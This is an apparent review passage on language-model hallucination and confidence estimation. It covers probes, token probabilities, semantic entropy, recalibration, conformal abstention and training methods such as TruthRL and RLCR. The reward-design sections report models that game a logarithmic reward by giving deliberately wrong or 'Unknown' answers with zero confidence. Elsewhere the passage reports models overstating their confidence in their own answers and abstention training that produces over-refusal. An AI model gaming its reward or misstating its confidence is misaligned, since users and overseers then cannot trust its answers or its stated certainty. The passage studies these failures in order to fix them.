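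Kumaran found a wider gap in the newer Gemma 4 31B. Activations recorded just after an answer predicted whether the model would later stand by it with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether it was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66. These scores for correctness are far below Orgad's, perhaps because the questions were hard and multiple-choice, which leaves fewer cases where the model obviously fails to recall an answer.

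The causal evidence is good for familiarity and for willingness to answer, but still thin for a general sense of truth. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama along its truth directions, the specialised ones made it favour correct answers more, while the general one made it slightly worse. The direction that best detects falsehood across subjects may therefore play little part in producing answers.

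### Is the fact missing, or only out of reach?

A model may also encode the right answer but fail to give it. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model showed no tendency to give the right answer, but made little difference where it was already mostly right. Gekhman's *Inside-Out* experiment found that a model can encode the right answer even when it never produced that answer in the experiment.

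Both studies used small models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in commercial models without needing their activations, which outsiders can't read. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could usually supply it when given the article's text up to that point. It counted as knowing the fact only if it usually answered each of four questions about it correctly, including two in the reverse direction (for example, giving a band's first venue and asking for the band).

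GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, they failed the stricter test on roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts, and with reasoning they still failed on 11–12%. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's failures were failures to recall a stored fact. Obscurity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed.

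In models designed for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored. Results on multiple-choice questions also support this, because models that struggled to answer reversed questions had no such trouble recognising the answer in a list.

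Most errors the strongest models make about facts found in Wikipedia are failures to use information they have stored. The test may overstate this a little, since a model can fail it by missing one question out of four, and the article's text may help it work out a fact it hasn't stored. The test is also weak evidence about facts such as a stranger's birthday or the details of an obscure paper, which models often haven't stored. Even with Wikipedia facts, the main problem for small models was that they hadn't stored them. The smallest Gemma 3 model had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the largest.

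A model that lacks a fact can still abstain if it has an internal signal that the fact is missing. The evidence on such signals comes from smaller models. In Llama 3 8B, 84% of errors were of a type that a probe separates well from correct answers, so most of its hallucinations were partly a failure to use an available signal. The other 16% came with little usable signal. Some of those may also be failures of recall, since a model that says Obama was born in Chicago was surely also trained on text that says he was born in Honolulu.

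These proportions come from different models and questions, so they can't be combined into one figure. They do suggest that the mix of errors changes as models improve. A stronger model has fewer gaps in its knowledge, and more of its remaining errors should concern subjects it recognises, where the internal signal that it doesn't know is weakest. Reasoning can recover some of the facts it misses, but this takes a lot of computation, and using it selectively requires the model to tell when its first answer is likely to be wrong.

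## How can a confidence estimate be obtained from a model?

A researcher can estimate a model's confidence in the answer "1934" in five main ways: read the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, ask it whether 1934 is right, ask it for a percentage, ask the question repeatedly and count how often 1934 comes back, or measure how much the repeated answers differ in meaning. Asking for a percentage and repeating the question work with any chatbot. Reading probabilities requires access that most leading commercial services don't offer, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026).

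### Token probabilities

The method that requires the least computation is to record the probability of each token as the model writes it, which software that runs an open model can do without generating extra text. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the confidence in option B.

Multiplying the token probabilities works badly for long answers. An answer of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, would get a confidence of about 0.00004. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities removes most of this effect. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared the two methods on school science questions, using a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. ECE was 0.58 with the product and 0.38 with the average, which is better but still poor.

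The confidence estimate also depends on the wording of the question. Kissling and colleagues asked a model about each fact in five wordings and averaged its confidence in the chosen answer, counting zero for any wording that led to a different answer. This cut calibration error from 0.11 to 0.03 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.19 to 0.05 for Gemma 3 12B. The models were small and chose from fixed lists of candidate answers, so the method may help less when models answer freely.

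Post-training can leave little information in the probabilities to average. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested base, post-trained and reasoning versions of open models on four multiple-choice tests. Many post-trained models put nearly all their probability on a single letter, question after question. Müller and colleagues call this polarization and distinguish it from overconfidence, because an overconfident model may still give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral were polarized, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept some probability on the other options. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers haven't published enough detail to check.

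Token probabilities can still help spot errors in free-form answers. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) scores an answer by how widely the model spread its probability at each token, combining the average spread with the largest. On eight question-answering tests, this score's ability to separate correct from incorrect answers in a single run was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that need many runs, though this does not show that the score is calibrated.

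If a commercial model hides its probabilities, a researcher can feed its answer to an open model and read that model's probabilities instead. But as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns, this measures the open model's uncertainty about the text, and the two models may have learned different things.

### Asking the model

Saurav Kadavath and others introduced a different use of token probabilities in 2022. They had a model answer a question, then asked it whether the answer was correct. The probability of "True" as the next token, called P(True), is the confidence estimate. Saadat and Nemzer recount that these estimates tracked accuracy in sufficiently large models. The method requires one extra query and access to token probabilities. A careful implementation also adds the probabilities of variants such as "true" and "TRUE", which are separate tokens.

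P(True) is less reliable than it once was, because post-training affects it too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to judge all four options of each MMLU question. Between the base model and the post-trained model in its chat format, the ECE of P(True) rose from 0.03 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.04 to 0.32 for Gemma 3 27B. Müller and colleagues found that many post-trained models gave a P(True) near 1 to almost every answer. On the school science questions, P(True) had an ECE of 0.32 to 0.34, depending on the prompt, which was only slightly better than the 0.38 for averaged token probabilities.

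Asking for a percentage is simpler and works through any chat window. When it fails, it is usually because the model gives nearly the same high number every time. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B gave the highest available confidence on 97.7% of test questions, though only 57% of its answers were right. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance, compared with 0.70 for the spread of the model's token probabilities.

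Larger models do better, though unevenly. Kale asked GPT-5.4 for its confidence after each answer and found an AUROC of 0.61 on trivia, 0.75 on mathematics and 0.69 on logic puzzles, with ECE between 0.19 and 0.32. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had AUROCs of 0.70, 0.79 and 0.70 on the same tasks. Among 200 wrong answers that Kale sorted by type, those containing invented facts had the highest average confidence, 76%, so a stated percentage is least useful for detecting hallucinations.

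Someone with access to token probabilities can get more from the same question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model rates its confidence with a digit from 0 to 9 and the researcher reads the probability of every digit:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

Suppose the model writes "9" after assigning probabilities of 0.6 to 9, 0.3 to 7 and 0.1 to 3. The written digit corresponds to 95% confidence, while the formula gives 83%. Two answers that both got a "9" can therefore have different confidence estimates under the formula.

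### Extra confidence in the model's own answers

The estimate also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported that models' confidence in an answer is higher when it appears in the conversation as their own reply than when the same answer appears in the user's message. They measured confidence with P(True), a percentage, and a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The table shows the increase in confidence, in percentage points, when the answer appeared as the model's own.

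| | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Six open models, MMLU without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Six open models, school mathematics | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Six open models, common misconceptions | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

A model's confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's message.

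Sycophancy would have had the opposite effect, raising the model's confidence in whatever the user proposed. But the user in this experiment expressed no opinion and only supplied a question "with answer", so the model had little to defer to. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly trusts its own output, on the assumption that it would have written something else if it had been unsure.

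Their remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right. This requires no extra resources and reduced average ECE on MMLU by 0.10 to 0.26. The gain in ordinary use may be smaller, because the researchers presented all four options in turn as the model's answer. Three quarters of the answers it judged were therefore wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The answers these models choose themselves are right about 73% of the time, so lowering confidence by 20 points could make some of the models underconfident. More encouragingly, some wrong options received a confidence near zero when placed in the user's message but up to 60% when presented as the model's own answer. For those options, moving the answer to the user's message would reveal errors that the usual way of asking misses.

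### Agreement and semantic entropy

Confidence in an answer can be estimated by running the model several times and taking the share of runs that produce that answer, without asking the model to assess itself. Suppose ten fresh attempts at the bridge question give 1934 seven times, 1931 twice and 1932 once. The estimated confidence in 1934 is 70%, although the model's underlying probability for it is about 59%. With ten samples, chance often moves the estimate by 15 points.

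Counting is easy for years and multiple-choice letters. For sentences, someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and others described in *Nature* in 2024, measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. A separate language model checks each pair of answers and puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in cluster $k$, the semantic entropy is

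$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

For the ten attempts at the bridge question, this gives −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. Other sets of ten answers compare as follows:

| Cluster sizes | Largest share | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.94 |
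| Ten different answers | 10% | 2.30 |

Entropy depends on how the minority answers are spread, while the largest share does not. But entropy has one value for the whole question, so a user who received "1932" would see the same 0.80 as one who received "1934", though only one attempt in ten supports 1932. Entropy is also not a probability. *HalluScan* divides it by its maximum, which gives 0.35 here, but nothing guarantees that 35% of such answers are wrong.

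Semantic entropy and agreement detect only errors that vary between samples, which is a serious limitation. If the model answers 1934 ten times out of ten, semantic entropy is zero and agreement is 100%, just as if it had answered 1931 every time. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) accordingly describes semantic entropy as a detector of confabulations, the kind of hallucination in which the made-up answer changes from one attempt to the next. Small models often get every sample wrong. In the Gemma 3 4B experiment, the model did so on 36.5% of 2,000 questions, and agreement could flag only those on which its wrong answers differed.

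The opposite mistake occurs when a question has several right answers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Katherine Ryan, a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. A model that names a different one of her professions each time is right every time but looks uncertain.

Sampling ten answers takes ten times as much compute as generating one, and a reasoning model generates another long chain of thought for each sample. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces the compute needed by training probes to predict semantic entropy from a single run, which requires access to the model's activations.

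### Temperature scaling and recalibration

Anyone with a set of graded answers can correct a model's confidence without touching the model. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues used on image networks, does this with a single number $T$. For a confidence $p$ that an answer is right, the corrected confidence $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%. With $T = 2$, the correction takes the square root of the odds, so a confidence of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) falls to 81% (odds of about 4.4 to 1).

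A temperature of 2 is close to the best fit for the answers of the overconfident model that answered 100 questions at three levels of confidence. The last column uses a more flexible correction, which replaces each confidence level with the share of graded answers at that level that were right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Temperature of 2 | Replaced by share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
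| 95% | 40 | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| 80% | 30 | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| 55% | 30 | 40% | 53% | 40% |
| ECE | | 0.135 before correction | 0.053 | 0 |

Temperature scaling nearly fixes the top two levels but not the lowest, because no temperature can move a right-or-wrong confidence from above 50% to below it. Platt scaling, which also shifts the odds by a constant factor, can do so. (Temperature scaling of a model's raw scores over several answer options has more freedom, since the probability of the leading option can then fall below 50%.)

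The perfect result in the last column overstates how well the correction works, because the same answers were used to fit and test it. With only 30 or 40 graded answers per level, the observed shares have standard errors of six to nine percentage points, so new answers would show some miscalibration. Flexible corrections need more labels than temperature scaling does.

Neither correction improves discrimination, so the eight wrong answers at the top level still have the same confidence as the 32 right ones. Correcting a polarized model is even less useful. If it gives 99% to everything and is right 65% of the time, the best correction gives 65% to everything. Müller and colleagues likewise note that temperature and Platt scaling can't recover information that the scores no longer contain.

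A correction can also fail when the type of question changes. In Kale's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far better calibrated on trivia than on logic puzzles, so a correction learned from the trivia would leave its confidence on the puzzles almost as badly calibrated as before.

Zhang and colleagues' method, XConf, adjusts a model's stated confidence according to the task. It stores the model's past tasks with the confidence it stated and whether it succeeded. For a new task, it finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded. It then shows the model some of this record, asks for a revised confidence, and averages that with the share. Unlike ordinary recalibration, this can change how answers rank by confidence, so it can improve discrimination.

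The researchers tested XConf on nine benchmarks with four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its AUROC matched or beat that of agreement across ten samples in 23 of 24 comparisons, with much lower ECE and a tenth as much generation. The comparison favours XConf somewhat, because only XConf could use graded outcomes, and because the researchers measured agreement on programming tasks by textual overlap, which can be low between two correct programs. On tasks where a model acts over many steps, abstaining on the least confident 10% raised the success rate by up to 8.7 points. That is close to the largest possible gain. If a model succeeds on 80% of tasks, discarding 10% that are all failures raises the rate only to 89%. Another model's records usually worked too, but not where the two models made different mistakes.

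### Abstaining with a guarantee

A user may care less about exact percentages than about a limit on errors. Conformal abstention provides one by choosing a threshold from graded answers. The model answers only if its confidence reaches the threshold $t$. With $n$ graded questions and a target error of $\alpha$, one picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{\text{errors}(t) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

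Here errors($t$) is the number of graded questions that the model would have answered wrongly at threshold $t$. The added 1 allows for the model answering the new question wrongly too. The chance that the model answers a new question and gets it wrong is then at most $\alpha$.

For the 100 answers in the example and a target of 10%, a threshold of 80% allows 17 errors, which gives (17 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 17.8%, and is too high. A threshold of 95% allows 8 errors, which gives (8 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 8.9%, so the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 95%. The calculation uses only the order of the confidences, so it works equally well before recalibration.

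The guarantee limits errors as a share of all questions, including those the model skips, so the error rate among the answers a user sees can exceed the target. The model in the example answers 40 questions and gets 8 wrong, which meets the 10% target, but 20% of its answers are wrong. The guarantee still holds when a model discriminates poorly, but the model may have to skip many more questions. The model that gives 65% confidence to every answer can either answer everything, with 35 errors, or answer nothing, so it can meet the target only by answering nothing.

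The guarantee assumes that the graded questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely. This holds if they are all random draws from the same pool. It fails if users start asking about a new subject, or if the developer updates the model after setting the threshold. Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies only to the average error rate, so the rate could be 2% on history and 18% on logic. Separate thresholds for each subject solve this, but each needs its own graded answers.

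### Comparisons on reasoning models

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement on 17 sets of questions, mostly multiple-choice. They used three open reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a small DeepSeek-R1. When they sampled several answers to a question, they averaged the stated confidences of the runs that gave the most common answer. They also tested a combination, the plain average of stated confidence and agreement. The table shows average AUROC.

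| | Mathematics | Science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Combination, 2 samples | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Combination, 8 samples | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Combining agreement with stated confidence over two samples worked better than using either method alone over eight. Two samples can only give an agreement of 50% or 100%, which leaves many ties, and the stated confidences help to break them. The exact weights given to the two measures hardly mattered. When the model reread its whole chain of thought and judged it, the AUROC was about the same as when it gave a number with its answer, so a second sample is a better use of the extra compute. Results varied a great deal by subject.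 On law questions, stated confidence from one sample had an AUROC of only 0.57, and the combination over eight samples reached 0.68.

Müller and colleagues seem to contradict these results. They tested 12 post-trained and reasoning models on science and mathematics questions, with ten samples per question, and concluded that agreement among the samples was well calibrated while stated confidence and P(True) failed. Much of the difference arises because Del and colleagues measured only discrimination, while Müller and colleagues judged the methods by calibration. Del and colleagues also tested only reasoning models, in which Müller and colleagues found stated confidence somewhat more informative, particularly in gpt-oss on hard questions.

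Averaging stated confidence over several samples doesn't make it well calibrated either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* averaged the confidence stated in the runs that agreed with the majority answer. Without the paper's own training method, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.18 on questions like those used in training and 0.31 on others.

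Comparisons between methods are most reliable when they use the same model and the same answers. ECE tends to favour more accurate models, even when their confidence is no more informative. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for accuracy in several ways, such as comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. With these controls, the model that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be worse calibrated.

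### Confidence in long answers

Most of Müller's long responses lead to one final answer, which is either right or wrong. But a biography contains dozens of claims, so a single confidence estimate for the whole text is ambiguous. *PIE* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that 70% could mean a 70% chance that every claim is right, or certainty that 70% of the claims are right.

Bouchard and colleagues therefore scored claims one by one. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, for biographies and for facts about subjects such as mountains and nerves. A language model split each response into claims, about 25 on average. The researchers then generated ten more responses to the same prompt, and a small model estimated how strongly each new response implied the claim. The claim's confidence score is the average of these estimates.

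This simple method did about as well as much more elaborate ones, and better than asking for a percentage. The best AUROC for each model ranged from 0.73 to 0.80 on biographies and from 0.67 to 0.72 on the other subjects. Scoring whole sentences worked less well because one sentence can mix true and false claims. Calibration was mediocre, with ECE rarely below 0.1. Using ten extra responses instead of five barely improved the results.

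The scores are good enough to make a text more accurate. When the researchers removed the less certain half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. But of every 100 claims, this removed about 27 true ones along with 23 false ones. The grading may have counted some true claims as false, because it relied on Wikipedia articles.

Semantic entropy can be misleading when applied to single claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) sorts 25 further responses by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy of the three groups. If all 25 contradict the claim, the entropy is zero, so the claim would look certain. The average support that Bouchard and colleagues use would be close to zero in that case, and would correctly mark the claim as doubtful.

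### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on whether token probabilities are available, how many extra answers one can generate, and whether anyone has graded past answers.

| Situation | Suitable method | Extra cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat access, one answer | Stated percentage, with the answer copied into a user message | One short query | Nearly every answer gets the same high number |
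| Chat access, small budget | Average of stated confidence and agreement over two attempts | One more answer | Percentages that are too high |
| Chat access, larger budget | Agreement across about ten attempts, or semantic entropy for free text | Nine more answers | Errors that the model repeats |
| Token probabilities, one answer | Spread of the token probabilities | Almost none | Polarization after post-training |
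| Many graded answers to similar questions | Recalibration, or a conformal threshold if the aim is to limit errors | Grading | Questions that differ from the graded ones |
| Long text | Support for each claim in about five further responses | Five more answers and about 125 comparisons | Loss of true claims |

Graded answers can be combined with any of the other methods and are usually worth collecting first. Even 100 of them show whether a model's confidence varies enough to be useful. If it doesn't, recalibration won't help, and the money is better spent on sampling more answers from the model. More samples won't reveal errors that the model repeats every time, so to catch those, someone has to check the answer against an outside source.

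## Can models be trained to say how sure they are?

Developers can use graded answers to train a model as well as to correct its confidence after the fact. Some methods teach the model to say "I don't know", and others teach it to attach a probability or a hedge to its answers. Both work well on questions like those used in training and less well on unfamiliar ones.

### Teaching "I don't know" by example

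In R-Tuning, one of the earliest methods, researchers find the questions a model gets wrong, then fine-tune it on examples that answer those questions with "I don't know" (*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, 2025). *R-Tuning* (2023) tested this on open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On the questions they answered, the trained models were much more accurate than models that answered everything. That alone doesn't show that the method is worth using, because this accuracy can rise even if a model also withholds many answers it would have got right.

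The labels also reflect which questions the model could answer before fine-tuning. If it later learns an answer it didn't know, the old label still trains it to say it doesn't know, and if it forgets a fact it knew, the label trains it to guess.

The labels also depend on the threshold researchers set for "I don't know". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their method with their own version of R-Tuning. They sampled 256 answers to each question and used "I don't know" as the label only if all 256 were wrong. The fine-tuning therefore taught the model to answer even questions it had got right only once in 256 attempts.

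### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning avoids stale labels because it grades the model's current answers at every step. Wei and colleagues' TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the exam scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend, with the penalty for a wrong answer set at 1.

The training algorithm samples a group of replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention, the average is −0.25, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. With two right answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the average is 0.25, and the abstention becomes less likely. Training therefore encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is the 50% threshold that a penalty of 1 implies. When Wei and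 colleagues scored abstentions −1 as well, the abstention rate quickly fell to almost zero.

The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B, answering from memory.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
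| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL made the model abstain about equally often, but on very different questions. After R-Tuning, the model was no more accurate on the questions it attempted than before, as would be expected if it had skipped questions at random. TruthRL removed about three fifths of the wrong answers and kept nearly all the right ones.

R-Tuning was more selective with Qwen2.5 7B, where it raised accuracy on attempted questions from 27% to 46%. But the model then abstained on 79% of questions and gave fewer than half as many right answers as before. Such over-refusal is the usual side effect of teaching a model to abstain.

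TruthRL also has a drawback, because it reduces right answers as well as wrong ones. When Llama could consult retrieved documents, training with the right-or-wrong reward led to 52.2% right answers and 47.7% wrong ones, compared with 44.4% and 18.8% for TruthRL. Per 100 questions, the user loses about 8 right answers and avoids about 29 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 27% as much harm as a right answer does good.

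A model trained this way still can't tell a user which of its answers are most likely to be right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is TruthRL's reward on a different scale. They then told the model not to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its ECE was 0.31, little better than the 0.37 of a model trained only to be right. Under this reward, answering beats abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so the model gains nothing by distinguishing a 55% chance from a 95% chance.

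### A reward for the right probability

Damani and colleagues' own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second is the Brier penalty for a single answer. A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

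$$p\,\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance. If the model states those probabilities as its confidence, the expected reward is 0.36 for the first answer and 0.09 for the second. Claiming 95% confidence in the first lowers its expected reward to about 0.24.

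The accuracy term is essential. Without it, an honest model's expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, so the model can get the maximum reward of zero by giving an absurd answer and reporting zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with the Brier penalty alone, its calibration became perfect but its accuracy fell to zero.

RLCR is closely related to exams that penalise wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that averaging exam scores over many answering thresholds produces such rewards. In the exam that corresponds to RLCR, the examiner draws the threshold $t$ at random after the model has stated its confidence, with low thresholds more likely than high ones (a density of $2(1-t)$). The model's answer counts only if its confidence is above the threshold, and a wrong answer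 that counts loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The average score is exactly the RLCR reward. Because any threshold might come up, the reward encourages accurate confidence across the whole range.

### Why a logarithmic penalty can reward wrong answers

Forecasters often use another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score. Combined with the same point for accuracy, it gives $1 + \ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The best confidence to state is still $q = p$, but the expected reward is then

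$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This doesn't always rise with $p$:

| Chance of being right | Expected reward, RLCR | Expected reward, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The model gets a higher expected reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong, with zero confidence, unless it has an answer with at least about a 65% chance of being right. A bigger bonus $\lambda$ for right answers lowers this threshold but can't remove it. The slope of the expected reward is $\lambda + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so some improbable answers always have a lower expected reward than a deliberate error. The Brier penalty is bounded, and a bonus of 1 is just large enough to outweigh it. If the Brier penalty is doubled, the problem returns with a threshold of 50%.

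In a small test, Damani and colleagues asked a model to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. With the logarithmic reward, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. With RLCR, it got 34.4% right. This problem did not occur on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two documents, where accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic reward and 62.1% with RLCR.

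Tan and colleagues found collapses on realistic tasks too. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on several datasets and compared the results with those from training with a reward for correctness alone. On one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy had ranged from 39% to 53% depending on difficulty, it fell to practically zero with either the logarithmic reward or the doubled Brier penalty. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the documents removed, the logarithmic reward cut accuracy from 63% to 20% on easy questions and from 21% to 2% on hard ones. In some cases the model had learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 to questions it could otherwise have attempted. Both rewards did much less damage on an easier set of mathematics problems, probably because more of the model's answers were above the threshold.

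A suitably weighted logarithmic reward is safe in theory if there is a limit on how close the stated confidence can get to 0 or 100%. But such a guarantee applies only to the best possible outcome of training. One reward that Tan and colleagues proved safe, a hybrid of the two rules, still reduced accuracy on easy problems in the first mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

### How well RLCR works

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, once on questions from HotpotQA and once on mathematics. They removed one or both of the necessary documents from two thirds of the HotpotQA training questions, so that training would include questions the model had little chance of getting right. They then tested each model on familiar tasks and on five or six unfamiliar ones, such as trivia and graduate-level science.

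| Training | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
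| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On familiar tasks, RLCR made the model far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward was asked to analyse its doubts before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 even without this analysis.

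On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR roughly halved the error compared with the right-or-wrong reward, but an ECE of 0.21 is still large. Results on individual tasks suggest that the error remained large because the model trained on HotpotQA had learned to express doubt but adjusted it far too little to the task. It got 12% of SimpleQA right, with an ECE of 0.34, and 91% of a set of common-sense questions right, with an ECE of 0.30. If nearly all the error on each task was in one direction, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA, which was too high, and 61% on the common-sense questions, which was too low.

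RLCR slightly penalises a model that gives every answer the same confidence. In the earlier example, where 65 of 100 answers are right, a model that gives 65% confidence to every answer earns an average reward of 0.4225, and one that uses the corrected levels of 80%, 70% and 40% earns 0.451. Distinguishing more reliable answers from less reliable ones therefore adds only about 0.03 per question. The model trained with RLCR still learned to vary its confidence, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.50 under the right-or-wrong reward.

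Damani and colleagues also tried leaving the answers unchanged and training a second model to judge them. On mathematics, this judge separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did (AUROC 0.78, against 0.67 for RLCR). But the judge trained on HotpotQA transferred less well to unfamiliar tasks (0.58, against 0.68 for RLCR). One reason they suggest is that the judge learned from a fixed set of answers, whereas an RLCR model has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve. That would be another advantage of fresh labels over stale ones, but no experiment tested this effect separately.

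RLCR reduced accuracy more in a later comparison. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward, with RLCR, and with their extension of RLCR.

| | Accuracy in mathematics: right-or-wrong | RLCR | RL-ARC | ECE on unfamiliar tasks: right-or-wrong | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
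| Qwen3 8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

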